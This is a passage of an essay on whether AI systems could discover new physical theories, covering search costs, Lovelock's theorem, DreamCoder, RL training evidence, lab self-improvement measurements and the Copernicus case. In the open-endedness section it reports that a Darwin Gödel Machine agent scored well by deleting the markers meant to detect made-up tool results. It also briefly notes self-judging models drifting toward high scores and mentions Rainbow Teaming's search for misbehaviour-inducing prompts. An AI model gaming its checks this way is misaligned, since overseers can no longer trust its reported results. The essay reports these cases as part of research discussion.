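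This only partly answers Zahavy's point about the shortage of data, because the guarantee covers new cases of the same kind as the old ones. Newton's law already predicted those extremely well, and general relativity differs from it mainly under conditions nobody had measured.

The equality of inertial and gravitational mass is a better case for compression. Experimenters had confirmed it to one part in a billion, or about 30 bits of precision. Recording that agreement takes 30 bits for every substance tested if a theory treats the two masses as unrelated, and none if it treats them as the same thing. A machine that counted bits would therefore detect the coincidence without Einstein's thought experiment about a man falling from a roof. But a Newtonian can avoid the repeated bits by stating once that the two masses are equal. Explaining the coincidence then saves only the length of that statement,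 and curved spacetime takes far longer to define. In 1912, compression gave a reason to investigate the coincidence, but little reason to accept curved spacetime.

### How large the search is

Suppose the formulas of physics are written with 20 different symbols, and the right one is 30 symbols long. There are $20^{30}$, or about $10^{39}$, strings of that length. *Diversity of EML-type operators* (Odrzywołek, 2026) reports a benchmark that substitutes 4.3 billion different numbers into an equation to see which ones solve it. This took 15 minutes in about 2004 and takes a hundredth of a second on a current graphics card. At that rate, trying all the strings would take about $8 \times 10^{19}$ years, which is billions of times the age of the universe. Computers have become 90,000 times faster on this benchmark since 2004, but that speedup increases the length of formula that can be searched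 in a given time by fewer than four symbols.

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, give a rule of thumb that shows what does help. The difficulty of a search is roughly

$$\text{breadth}^{\text{depth}}$$

where breadth is the number of plausible choices at each step and depth is the number of steps. A trained generator reduces the breadth. If it can narrow 20 choices to 2, only $2^{30}$ strings remain, about a billion, and the graphics card needs less than three milliseconds. New concepts reduce the depth. If five new symbols shorten the formula from 30 symbols to 10, the breadth rises to 25, but $25^{10}$ strings take less than four minutes.

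A generator trained on existing physics may assign a low probability to the crucial step. Suppose it gives the right choice a probability of one half at 29 of the 30 steps and one in a million at the other. It then needs about $5 \times 10^{14}$ attempts on average, which take 21 minutes at the same speed. With five such unlikely steps, the time rises to more than $10^{18}$ years. Search can therefore find a derivation with one very unlikely step, but not one with several, unless it can confirm each of them before attempting the next. Tao found that AI tools lacked this ability.

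Testing a theory of gravity takes much longer than substituting a number into an equation. At a thousand tests a second, the search with one leap would take 17,000 years on a single machine, or six days on a million machines. That is a lot of computing, but it isn't impossible in the way that blind search is.

### Lovelock's theorem

Sometimes the physics leaves almost nothing to search. The mathematical physicist David Lovelock proved in 1971 that once gravity is the curvature of a four-dimensional metric, a few simple conditions nearly determine Einstein's equation. The theorem concerns the side of the equation that describes gravity, a tensor $A_{\mu\nu}$ (an array of quantities that changes in a fixed way when the coordinates change). Its conditions are:

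- Spacetime has four dimensions.
- $A_{\mu\nu}$ depends only on the metric and its first and second derivatives, all at the same point.
- $A_{\mu\nu}$ is symmetric, so that swapping its two indices changes nothing.
- Its divergence is zero, which is the form that a conservation law takes in curved spacetime.

Then the only possibility is

$$A_{\mu\nu} = a\,G_{\mu\nu} + b\,g_{\mu\nu}, \qquad G_{\mu\nu} = R_{\mu\nu} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,g_{\mu\nu}R$$

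where $a$ and $b$ are constants, $R_{\mu\nu}$ is the Ricci tensor and $R$ is the curvature scalar. Earlier versions of the theorem also assumed that the second derivatives enter in the simplest way, linearly, but Lovelock showed that in four dimensions this assumption is unnecessary.

The last two conditions come from matter. The tensor $T_{\mu\nu}$ for energy and momentum is symmetric, and its divergence is zero because energy and momentum are conserved, so whatever equals it must have the same properties. The limit to second derivatives keeps the equations similar in kind to Newton's. Setting $A_{\mu\nu}$ proportional to $T_{\mu\nu}$ gives

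$$G_{\mu\nu} + \Lambda g_{\mu\nu} = -\kappa T_{\mu\nu}$$

The infinite set of candidate equations has shrunk to a choice of two numbers, κ and the cosmological constant Λ. Agreement with Newtonian gravity fixes κ, and observation shows that Λ is tiny. With Λ set to zero, the equation is Einstein's equation of November 25, 1915, rearranged.

The theorem also explains why Einstein's first attempt in Zurich failed. The Ricci tensor generally has a nonzero divergence, so it can't equal $-\kappa T_{\mu\nu}$ for ordinary matter. Computer algebra could reject that equation in moments and accept the corrected one. Hilbert, who quickly chose the curvature scalar, also had almost no alternative. In 1917 Hermann Vermeil proved that it is the only scalar that can be built from the metric and its first and second derivatives and is linear in the second derivatives, apart from multiplying it by a constant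 or adding a constant to it.

A few rival theories remain possible because a theorist can reject one of the conditions. Some add another field alongside the metric, and others use higher derivatives or extra dimensions. But the list of such departures is short, and a search program could go through them one at a time.

### Searching for the metric

A sceptic can accept all of this. Zahavy grants that a model could do the deductions from Einstein's assumptions. Lovelock's theorem has the most important of those assumptions built in, since anyone able to state the theorem already knows that gravity might be a metric. Lovelock also proved it 56 years after Einstein had the equation.

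A machine can also search for the metric, by searching over which mathematical structure plays which role in physics. The mathematics of curved spaces was in print by 1901. Suppose a library contains 10,000 mathematical structures, and each could play any of 100 roles. That gives a million pairings, including "the gravitational field is the metric of a curved spacetime". This search is the same size as the single leap in the calculation above. Theorems like Lovelock's would make some pairings quick to explore, because they establish which equations those pairings allow.

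Physicists eventually found an even shorter list. In a theory that respects special relativity, the simplest candidates for a gravitational field have one, four or ten components at each point. A four-component field, as in electromagnetism, would make masses repel each other the way like charges do. Gunnar Nordström worked out a one-component theory by 1913, but it makes Mercury's orbit drift in the wrong direction. That leaves the ten-component field. Requiring it to respond to its own energy leads to Einstein's equation under mild assumptions, even if the derivation starts with flat spacetime. A machine could reach general relativity this way after ruling out the one- and four-component fields.

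This seems to be the best argument that search is enough, but it relies on hindsight. Nobody in 1912 had the classification of fields that makes these three the obvious candidates. A machine with only the knowledge of that year would have had to find the classification first, or try a much longer list.

The machine would also need some signal that the old theory's vocabulary was inadequate. *Sheaf-Theoretic Transport and Obstruction for Detecting Scientific Theory Shift in AI Agents* (2026) proposes that the machine first try limited adjustments to the old theory, then look for the smallest extension of the theory's language only if none of them removes the conflict. The paper covers the diagnosis and leaves the extension to later work. Applied to gravity, this rule would have stopped the search before the machine extended the language, because Poincaré and Minkowski removed the conflict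 with special relativity by adjusting Newton's law.

### DreamCoder

DreamCoder, which Ellis and colleagues built, extends its own language. It solves small tasks by writing programs. For example, it may be given a few lists of numbers, each paired with the correct output list, and have to find the rule that connects them. It repeats a cycle of three phases.

In the waking phase, the system searches for a program that solves each task, starting with the programs a neural network ranks as most likely. In the abstraction phase, it rewrites its solutions in many equivalent ways and looks for pieces they have in common. It adds a piece to its library if doing so reduces the combined length of the library and the solutions. In the dreaming phase, it assembles random programs from the library, runs them to create practice tasks, and trains the neural network on both these and the real tasks. A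 better library produces better practice tasks, which improve the network. The system can then solve harder tasks, and their solutions supply new pieces for the library.

When written in the basic instructions DreamCoder starts with, the solutions to "double every number in the list" and "subtract one from every number in the list" look quite different. After the right rewriting, both contain the pattern "do something to every item", which programmers call map, and DreamCoder adds this pattern to its library. This example has about $10^{14}$ possible rewritings, which DreamCoder can handle because it stores them in a compact form that shares their common parts.

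Concepts then build on one another. In one run, DreamCoder learned to filter a list, used that to find the largest number, used that to find the nth largest, and finally sorted lists by taking the largest, second largest and so on. The sorting program makes 5 calls to the library, and DreamCoder found it in less than 10 minutes. The same program written in the original instructions needs 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute force would take more than $10^{72}$ years to find it.

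They also gave it numerical data from 60 physical laws and mathematical identities taken from exam cheat sheets. It started with arithmetic and general operations on lists, and after eight cycles it had learned 93 percent of the laws and identities. Along the way it invented vector addition and the dot product, and then a general inverse-square pattern that it used for both Newton's law of gravity and Coulomb's law of electric force.

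DreamCoder found the inverse-square pattern without being given it, so machines can form some useful concepts. But people chose the 60 laws and supplied data in which the relevant quantities were already separated. The tasks also included two inverse-square laws, so a shared concept was immediately useful, whereas there was no second law in which to reuse the metric.

Some newer systems apply the same preference for short programs to neural networks. *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (2026) describes one that learns its own basic operations. The system multiplies an explanation's error by a fixed factor for each additional step, so it chooses a longer explanation only if that explanation fits much better.

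### Builder and Breaker

In *Self-Revising Discovery Systems for Science*, Wang and Buehler (2026) try this on real measurements. They use "discovery" only for a change in the types of object, operation, tool or verifier that a system works with, and count finding a new combination within a fixed set of types as search. They prove that repeating a fixed procedure can't produce an object of a new type, though this follows almost directly from how they define a fixed procedure.

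The test case is the flexibility of proteins. X-ray crystallography gives each atom a B-factor, which measures how blurred its position is and so roughly how much it moves. One part of the system, the Breaker, picks proteins that the current formula is likely to get wrong. The Builder proposes changes to the formula. A gate then refits the old and new versions to all the data so far, and accepts the new one only if it gives a shorter total description.

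Over four rounds, 25 of 388 proposed changes passed the gate. The three successive revisions of the formula saved 9.0, 37.3 and 54.3 bits. The final formula multiplies two quantities: how loosely a part of the protein is held by its neighbors, and how much that part participates in the protein's slowest collective motion. Wang and Buehler call the product "mode-conditioned compliance" and count it as a discovery by their definition.

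That description is generous, because the system had both underlying quantities from the start, an earlier revision already contained a product, and statisticians routinely try multiplying two variables together. Wang and Buehler also say that people still choose the initial types "by engineering choice", and that learning them from data is an open problem. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) objects that showing something is new doesn't establish how strong a claim the evidence supports. The final formula accounts for only about 41 percent of the variation in its data, although the data had deliberately been made harder by then.

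The gate worked as the compression account predicts. The data grew almost tenfold, from 122 to 1,171 observations, while the formula grew only from 44 to 59 bits. The last two revisions shortened it by removing terms that no longer saved more bits than they took to state. So an automatic score can keep a theory compact as the data grow, at least when the new concepts are close to the old ones.

### Testing a larger change of concepts

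Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ULTRADISCOVERY*, tested whether AI agents can make a bigger change. They built an artificial world with five areas and taught the agents a theory in which every visible object is a separate individual with its own rate of activity. The theory fits the first cases exactly but then starts to fail, because a single hidden individual can act through several objects in turn. Each area allows a local repair to the old theory, such as a capacity limit or a priority list, but only the hidden individual explains all five.

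When eleven models in a basic setup had to find the new representation themselves, they gave up the original assumption in an average of 46.1 percent of episodes. None of them proposed the hidden individual or rewrote the variables. Two stronger systems, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each running in its own company's agent software, explored more of the world, and one rewrote the variables without being told how. Both the models and the software were different, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

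At the end, each agent had to predict the result of an experiment it had not seen. No system predicted it exactly within 200 actions, although a scripted route needs only 39. With 600 actions, one system succeeded once, after it was given a description of the hidden structure and the scattered evidence was lined up for it.

These results support the sceptics' claim that agents find it much easier to reject a theory than to replace its concepts. But giving agents the new concepts helped little, which is awkward for the sceptics. Agents requested three times as many experiments but made only about one more of the eighteen possible findings. At least in this world, much of the difficulty lay in putting the evidence together once agents had the new concept.

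### Is all discovery search?

Odrzywołek makes the more radical claim that new knowledge is "always brute-force search in disguise" and that people usually add the justification afterward. He argues that a machine can enumerate algorithms too, and use any good one it finds to speed up every later search. This is his reply to the objection that a good mathematician uses an algorithm instead of trying every number.

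Odrzywołek has an impressive example, the operation

$$\operatorname{eml}(x, y) = e^x - \ln y$$

Together with the number 1, eml can produce every function on a scientific calculator. Since $\ln 1 = 0$, $\operatorname{eml}(x, 1)$ is $e^x$. The logarithm takes three steps, as $\operatorname{eml}(1, \operatorname{eml}(\operatorname{eml}(1, x), 1))$ equals $\ln x$. Odrzywołek found the operation by having a computer search through candidate operations and the formulas each could build, and then verified the result extensively by hand. Most people would have said that no such operation existed. But the research program had only rediscovered known results in the decade before, and a person had decided that such an operation was worth looking for.

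The general claim uses "search" for any process that selects one possibility from many, which includes choosing a word and whatever Einstein did. Search in that sense can find new theories, but this gives no reason to expect AlphaEvolve to find one. To be testable, the claim must specify roughly how many candidates the process considers, and where the language for expressing them and the test for judging them come from. Einstein's papers from 1907 to 1912 contain a handful of ideas about gravity, which looks nothing like enumeration.

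A defender could say that evolution, education and centuries of physics had already done most of the searching and left Einstein with an excellent generator. That may well be true, and a language model gets some of the same benefit from its training text. Whether it gets enough depends on how many unfamiliar steps the theory needs and how low a probability the model assigns to each. In the calculation above, going from one such step to five raised the time from 21 minutes to far longer than the age of the universe.

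## What self-improvement would add

The search with five unlikely steps took longer than the age of the universe because its generator never improved. If a successor model raised the probability of each of those steps from one in a million to one in a thousand, the search would take about 2,500 years on one graphics card, and a million cards would finish it within a day. Self-improvement could therefore make an enormous difference, provided the program recognizes the right formula when it generates it.

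### Generator, search and evaluator

A self-improving loop can improve the generator, so that good ideas come up more often. It can make the search more efficient, by trying more candidates for the same money or abandoning hopeless ones sooner. It can also improve the evaluator, the part that decides which candidates to keep. The evaluator may be a strict verifier like Lean, but it may also be a language model or a person with good taste.

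A hypothetical example shows how much the effects of these gains differ. Suppose one proposal in 10,000 is a real advance, and the evaluator passes 90 percent of real advances and 1 percent of everything else. Out of 10,000 proposals, it passes about 100 bad ones and probably the one real advance, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the proposals that pass are real advances. A search that runs ten times as fast produces ten times as many passing proposals, but the share of real advances stays the same. A generator that produces real advances ten times as often raises that share to about 8 percent. An evaluator that passes only 1 bad proposal in 10,000 raises it to nearly half, with the original generator and speed.

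The generator also learns from whatever the evaluator accepts. If 100 of its 101 training examples are mistakes that look good, training mostly makes it better at producing such mistakes. *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (Zhao, 2026), a Chinese survey of self-improving systems, gives an example from a method called Meta-Rewarding. A language model judged its own answers and then judged those judgments, and in the second role it drifted toward high scores.

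*AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) lists what a system could change about itself: its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), training data, objective, architecture and code. For decades AI systems changed only their weights. Now models also write training data and score their own work, but Weston and Foerster, who work at Meta, consider the reliability of those scores an open problem. A system can improve its scoring only if it finds out which scores were wrong, which takes seconds for a proof but may take decades for a new concept.

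### Does training widen what a model can solve?

The main evidence about the generator comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on the attempts a verifier marks as correct. Researchers disagree about whether this training enables a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

They test this with a measure called pass@k. The model gets k attempts at a problem and receives credit if at least one is right. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of credit is

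$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a model solves problem A in 20 percent of attempts and problem B in 1 percent. Training raises A to 90 percent and lowers B to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 10.5 to 45 percent. But the trained model can never score above 50 percent, however many attempts it gets, because it never solves B. The original model overtakes it at 11 attempts per problem and scores 96 percent with 256.

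*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found much the same behaviour in real models. It compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after such training, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better on the first attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models (the versions before training) caught up and then went ahead on every benchmark. On one set of mathematics and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. The base models were also already fairly likely to write the solutions that the trained models produced. Training a model on a stronger model's answers did widen the range of problems it could solve, but the best model in the world has no stronger model to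 learn from.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) criticizes pass@k for giving credit to lucky answers. The answer to a mathematics problem is often a single number, and a model that produces enough bad arguments will sometimes reach it by chance. When the measure also required correct reasoning, training improved results at every value of k.

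Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and read the solutions to the hardest problems. In one set of 25 questions that the base model had answered, 24 had at least one sound solution, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. On a harder set, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the trained model. These samples are small, but the same pattern appears in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests, so luck is probably not the whole explanation.

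The main evidence for the other side is *ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia. They trained a small model (1.5 billion parameters) for an unusually long time, more than 2,000 steps, on mathematics, programming, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following. First-attempt accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points in mathematics and 55 in the logic puzzles, where the original model had got almost nothing right. The trained model also solved some problems that the original never solved, however many attempts it was given.

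According to *The Invisible Leash* (2025), the second camp explains the difference by arguing that base models win at high k only in fields where they had already had a lot of training, such as mathematics, and that reinforcement learning can add much more elsewhere. The paper itself concludes that the current recipe mostly preserves the range of problems a base model can solve.

Both sets of results make sense given how the training works. If every attempt at a problem fails, the model has no success to learn from. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and gets 16 attempts during training, all 16 will fail 98 percent of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) concludes that the model learns nothing from the problems that most need new reasoning, and that it needs some outside structure first. A curriculum supplies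 easier problems that lead up to the hard ones. Zhao describes another kind of help, a method called STaR. When the model fails, the program gives it the correct answer and prompts it to work out the reasoning backward.

A puzzle designer knows the answers and can make easier versions of the puzzle, but nobody knows the answer when the problem is to find an unknown theory of nature, and it isn't obvious what easier versions of that problem would be. The experiments also used models far smaller than the ones that solved famous problems in 2026, so they can't show how much the larger models would improve with longer training.

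Pass@k also overstates how useful a model is when no one can identify the correct attempt. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, someone with a verifier can discard the other 999. In fields where answers are hard to check, much of the base models' wider range is unusable, even if it is real.

### How far self-improvement has gone

The most independent measurement comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They estimated that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate.

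Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind this, measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has grown 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4.

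METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speedup. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speedup. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

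Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. According to the Associated Press' *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), Claude "leads" a task if it can do most of it from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that the company collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carry out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the degree of automation on a scale from no AI to full autonomy. More than 90 percent of the work reached at least the level of collaboration, and none reached full autonomy. The 26 percent is therefore one model's rating of its own role, and it doesn't show whether Claude leads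 the tasks that matter most.

OpenAI's self-improvement index tests a model on tasks such as debugging research systems, speeding up the low-level programs that run on graphics chips, running machine-learning experiments and improving another model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9 percent in July 2026, against 41.7 percent for GPT-5.5. Zhao points out that OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks, their weights or the formula that combines them. The score therefore cannot be read as a pass rate or as the fraction of the way to recursive self-improvement.

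OpenAI also counts effort. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This figure measures how long agents run, including any time they spend on bad ideas. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. According to Long's *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”*, deciding what to do makes up only a very small share of what the agents produce.

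None of these measures shows whether improved systems are better at making the next improvement. In September, Zhao found no good public evidence that they are. The best example in the survey is AIDE², which ran unattended for eight days and produced seven successively better versions of itself. The gains carried over to tasks it had not seen, but nobody showed that the later versions were better at making improvements. METR's later result is more suggestive, but a company whose rate of progress doubled once and then stayed constant would produce the same numbers.

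### The case for finding the missing method

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks the speedup could compound very fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Cotra's argument starts from how much AI must already be speeding up individual researchers.

Progress in AI comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. For total progress to double, the contribution from methods must triple if it used to be half of the total, or grow by a factor of 2.5 if it was two-thirds. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two are about equally important, so that progress in methods grows with the square root of labor. Methods that improve 2 to 3 times as fast then require 4 to 9 times the labor. Because the easiest ideas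 are found first, Cotra roughly guesses that the labor required today is 10 times as much. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of 12.

If better models keep increasing this factor, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. But the rate of improvement grows with the square root of labor, so another tenfold gain in labor would make methods improve only about three times as fast, unless computing power for experiments also grew.

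Weston and Foerster make the argument that bears most directly on new theories. AI has advanced through a series of paradigm shifts, such as training large networks on web text and later training them on verifiable problems. Each took human researchers a great deal of work and many dead ends. Faster research should therefore turn up the shifts that are still missing. (They want people to stay in the loop, partly for safety and partly because they expect joint research to get there sooner.)

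Someone who accepts this can still agree with almost everything Zahavy or Cao and Yang say about current systems. Perhaps an AI needs a world model, a permanent store of concepts or much better judgment before it can produce something like general relativity. Those are all problems for AI research, which AI is already speeding up.

The evidence so far doesn't settle whether AI can find such a method. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that years of trying to use AI to improve AI had brought minor gains but no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who calls full autonomy a terrible idea, told the AP that companies are now much closer to those leaps. According to Zhao, most agents tested on the AI4AI-Bench benchmark still don't change the core learning algorithm, which is where one would expect a paradigm shift to appear.

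### Where checking is cheap

In *Where Self-Improving AI is the Beginning of Infinity*, Catalini gives a sceptical reply: a loop compounds when each new idea can build on earlier ones, which requires someone to have checked the earlier ones. In mathematics and software, checking is fast and nearly free. In business strategy or frontier science it takes as long as it always has, so ideas that are easy to generate accumulate unchecked. Catalini adds that AI has its greatest advantage when it combines distant fields, and those combinations are often the hardest to check because no discipline has the right tests or experts.

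Suppose a project takes 100 days, 20 of which go to deciding what is worth doing and waiting for the evidence. If AI makes the other 80 days of work ten times as fast, the project takes 28 days. Even if AI did that work instantly, the project would still take 20. Long reports a similar warning from OpenAI's researchers, who say that the tasks that are hardest to automate may take up more of people's time and become the new bottleneck.

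Catalini names simulation as a possible exception. If a computer could simulate experiments realistically, it could test ideas as fast as it could run the simulations. That would help with designing drugs or robots, whose basic physics is known, but much less with finding a new theory of gravity, because a simulator built on Newton's laws produces results that agree with them.

Catalini's own essay weakens this reply, however. Catalini classes AI research as a field where results can be checked with almost no effort, because a new training method gets a benchmark score almost at once. If so, the loop should compound there and may find the missing method, even though physics is slow to check. The sceptic has to argue that benchmarks would fail to detect this particular method. That is plausible if the method improves judgment. A laboratory can easily measure whether a new model writes faster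 code, but to select for better judgment of scientific ideas it needs a test of that judgment, and nobody seems to have a good one. Whether such judgment can be tested seems more central to the dispute than the speed of the loop.

### Getting past fixed goals

Researchers in a field called open-endedness think the fixed goal is the problem, and want systems that keep producing new and interesting things without a final target. Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026) summarizes a 2026 talk in which Roberta Raileanu, who leads the open-endedness team at Google DeepMind, set out a program for scientific discovery.

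Raileanu observes that AI agents improve quickly on open research problems and then stall, while human experts continue to improve. The agents are good at varying and combining known methods. Raileanu attributes the stall to hill climbing, which means always taking the step that raises the score. This method gets stuck once no small change helps, even if a much better solution exists elsewhere. For example, an inventor in the 1800s could not have reached the personal computer by making better abacuses. The computer needed the vacuum tube, which engineers developed to amplify radio signals. Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman call such inventions stepping stones and argue that people never make them with the eventual use in mind.

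General relativity had such stepping stones in Riemann's geometry and the Entwurf theory.

The program has three parts. The first is ordinary reinforcement learning, for problems where a reward measures progress. The second keeps a varied population of ideas and rewards novelty and interest as well as performance. Raileanu's team used this method in Rainbow Teaming, which searches for prompts that make a language model misbehave. It arranges the prompts in a grid by type of risk and style of attack. A prompt needs to beat only the others in its own cell, and a trick from one cell can be the starting point for a prompt in another. A single ranking would have discarded many of these prompts early. The third part trains a system on the process of discovery itself, and for this the team built DiscoBench, which can generate more than 400 million AI research tasks. Training an agent on more tasks,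 and on more varied ones, improved its results on tasks it had not seen.

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, has applied similar ideas to self-improvement. In 2025 he and his colleagues presented the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. It keeps an archive of earlier versions, including mediocre ones, and can branch from any of them. Its score on a benchmark of real programming problems rose from 20 to 50 percent. The underlying language model never changed, and people chose the benchmark. In a side experiment meant to stop agents from making up tool results, one version scored well by removing the markers used to detect made-up results.

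Richard Socher, the founder of Recursive Superintelligence, has the most ambitious version of the plan. "AI is code, and AI can code," he said in Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*. He argued that closing that loop correctly could automate the scientific method. Most of the difficulty still lies in closing it correctly, since the scientific method includes deciding what counts as a good result.

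An open-ended system isn't limited to a single fixed goal, but it still needs a way to measure novelty and interest. Raileanu's stopgap is to have a language model estimate what a person would find interesting. This keeps ideas that aren't useful yet. But a model trained on what physicists wrote before 1912 would probably have learned their interests too, and most of them thought small differences in how bodies fall were unimportant. Raileanu acknowledges the problem: "The key is, do you have the right signal?"

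### From checkable tasks to judgment

If training on checkable tasks also improved judgment on uncheckable ones, the loop would improve its evaluator without extra work. There is little evidence on whether this happens, and most of it is discouraging.

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updates its tests of how long a task AI can complete and adds tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, while some of their other abilities kept growing exponentially. This shows that judgment lags behind, but a single round of tests can't show whether it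 is improving slowly or not at all.

Anthropic asked Claude to choose the next step in real research sessions. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* explains that the sessions came from just before a researcher took a wrong turn, and that Claude's score is how often it picked a better step. The score rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports. The rise may reflect better research taste, but beating a choice that turned out badly is much easier than beating a typical one. It also has many possible causes besides training on checkable tasks. Anthropic cautions that Claude has not yet shown the taste to choose which problems matter most.

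The most informative experiment on forecasting which ideas will work is probably in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues. They showed models pairs of AI research ideas and asked which would do better on benchmarks. OpenAI's o3, a model with extensive training on checkable problems, did no better than chance. They then trained GPT-4.1 on about 6,000 pairs with known results and let it look up papers, and it got 77 percent right. On a subset about language processing, it scored 64 percent and human experts scored 49 percent.

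In this experiment, the skill did not develop alongside ability in mathematics and programming, but a model could learn it directly from past results. This supports the optimists' case for AI research, where laboratories run thousands of experiments and learn most of the outcomes within days. But physics has far fewer than 6,000 pairs of rival fundamental theories with known winners to learn from.

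## Can a theory be checked when it is first proposed?

Search with a verifier works only if better theories tend to get better scores. In the March 2026 interview with Patel, Tao said that a correct theory often looks worse at first. His main example was Nicolaus Copernicus, who in 1543 put the Sun at the center of the planets' orbits. According to Tao, this system was simpler than Ptolemy's ancient Earth-centered one but much less accurate, because astronomers had been refining Ptolemy's for a thousand years. The Sun-centered system became more accurate only with Kepler's work in the early 1600s. Patel concluded that it can take decades or even millennia to confirm a correct idea, and that people keep such ideas in the meantime by using judgment that nobody knows how to turn into a training signal.

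### Copernicus, Ptolemy and Kepler

Copernicus's system was not "much less accurate" than Ptolemy's, at least by the best records of the time. The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe spent 37 years comparing his own observations with tables based on each system. Inference's *Ptolemy versus Copernicus* collects 301 of his comparisons of longitude, the position of a planet, the Sun or the Moon along the zodiac. Copernicus was closer in 172 of them and Ptolemy in 122, with 7 ties. Copernicus did far better on Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, and Ptolemy on the Sun and Venus. In latitude, the distance above or below the Sun's yearly path, Ptolemy was closer in 118 comparisons and Copernicus in 76. Many of the longitude comparisons come from the same few weeks, so they are not 301 independent tests.

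The evidence doesn't show that Copernicus's predictions were much better than Ptolemy's, either. Counterbalance's *Two Mythological Arguments* points out that the two systems are so close geometrically that moving the Sun to the center does not by itself improve the predictions. It also calls it a myth that medieval astronomers kept adding circles to Ptolemy's system, which counts against Tao's remark about ever more complicated fixes. Both systems could be badly wrong. Gingerich's *The great Martian catastrophe and how Kepler fixed it* (2011) reports that in August 1593 the Copernican tables put Mars more than 4 degrees from where Brahe saw it, and the Ptolemaic tables put it more than 5 degrees off on the other side.

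Kepler cut the largest errors for Mars to about half a degree by repositioning the Earth's orbit, then to about 2 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree) by making the orbits ellipses. He published the ellipse in 1609. A weaker version of Tao's claim therefore holds, since a program that scored theories on predicted positions would have given Copernicus little advantage for 66 years. Better data helped Kepler make these improvements. Tao credits Brahe with ten times the precision of any earlier observer, while Kuhn, in *Assimilation of Copernican Astronomy*, says Brahe's planetary positions were accurate to about 4 arcminutes, more than twice as good as the best ancient ones. That was accurate enough to reveal the 8-arcminute discrepancy that led Kepler to give up circles.

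Brahe also tried to settle the matter with a single experiment. In Ptolemy's system Mars never comes closer to the Earth than the Sun does, while in Copernicus's it comes within about half the Sun's distance. A nearby planet should shift slightly against the stars between evening and morning, as the observer's viewpoint changes. In 1587 Brahe found the shift that Copernicus's system required. But the Solar System is 20 times larger than astronomers then believed, so the real shift was much too small to see with the naked eye. Brahe had found one because his correction for the way air bends light was wrong. His test had supported the right theory by accident, and he stopped mentioning the result when he found the error.

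Even a good measurement would not have distinguished Copernicus's system from Tycho Brahe's, because both give the same distances. In Brahe's system, the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles the Earth. Vanin (2026), in *The Tychonic system*, calls this arrangement implausible, but a table of planetary positions can't show that.

Other evidence counted against a moving Earth. The stars did not appear to shift over the year, so if the Earth moved, they had to be enormously far away. The astronomer Johann Georg Locher objected that, at such distances, a bright star would have to be larger than the Earth's orbit to look as big as it does, according to Church Life Journal's *Science Against Copernicus in the Age of Galileo*. Nobody knew then that the apparent disks of stars are a blurring effect, and astronomers did not measure the yearly shift until 1838. A scorer that used all the evidence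 available in 1600 might well have ranked Copernicus below Brahe.

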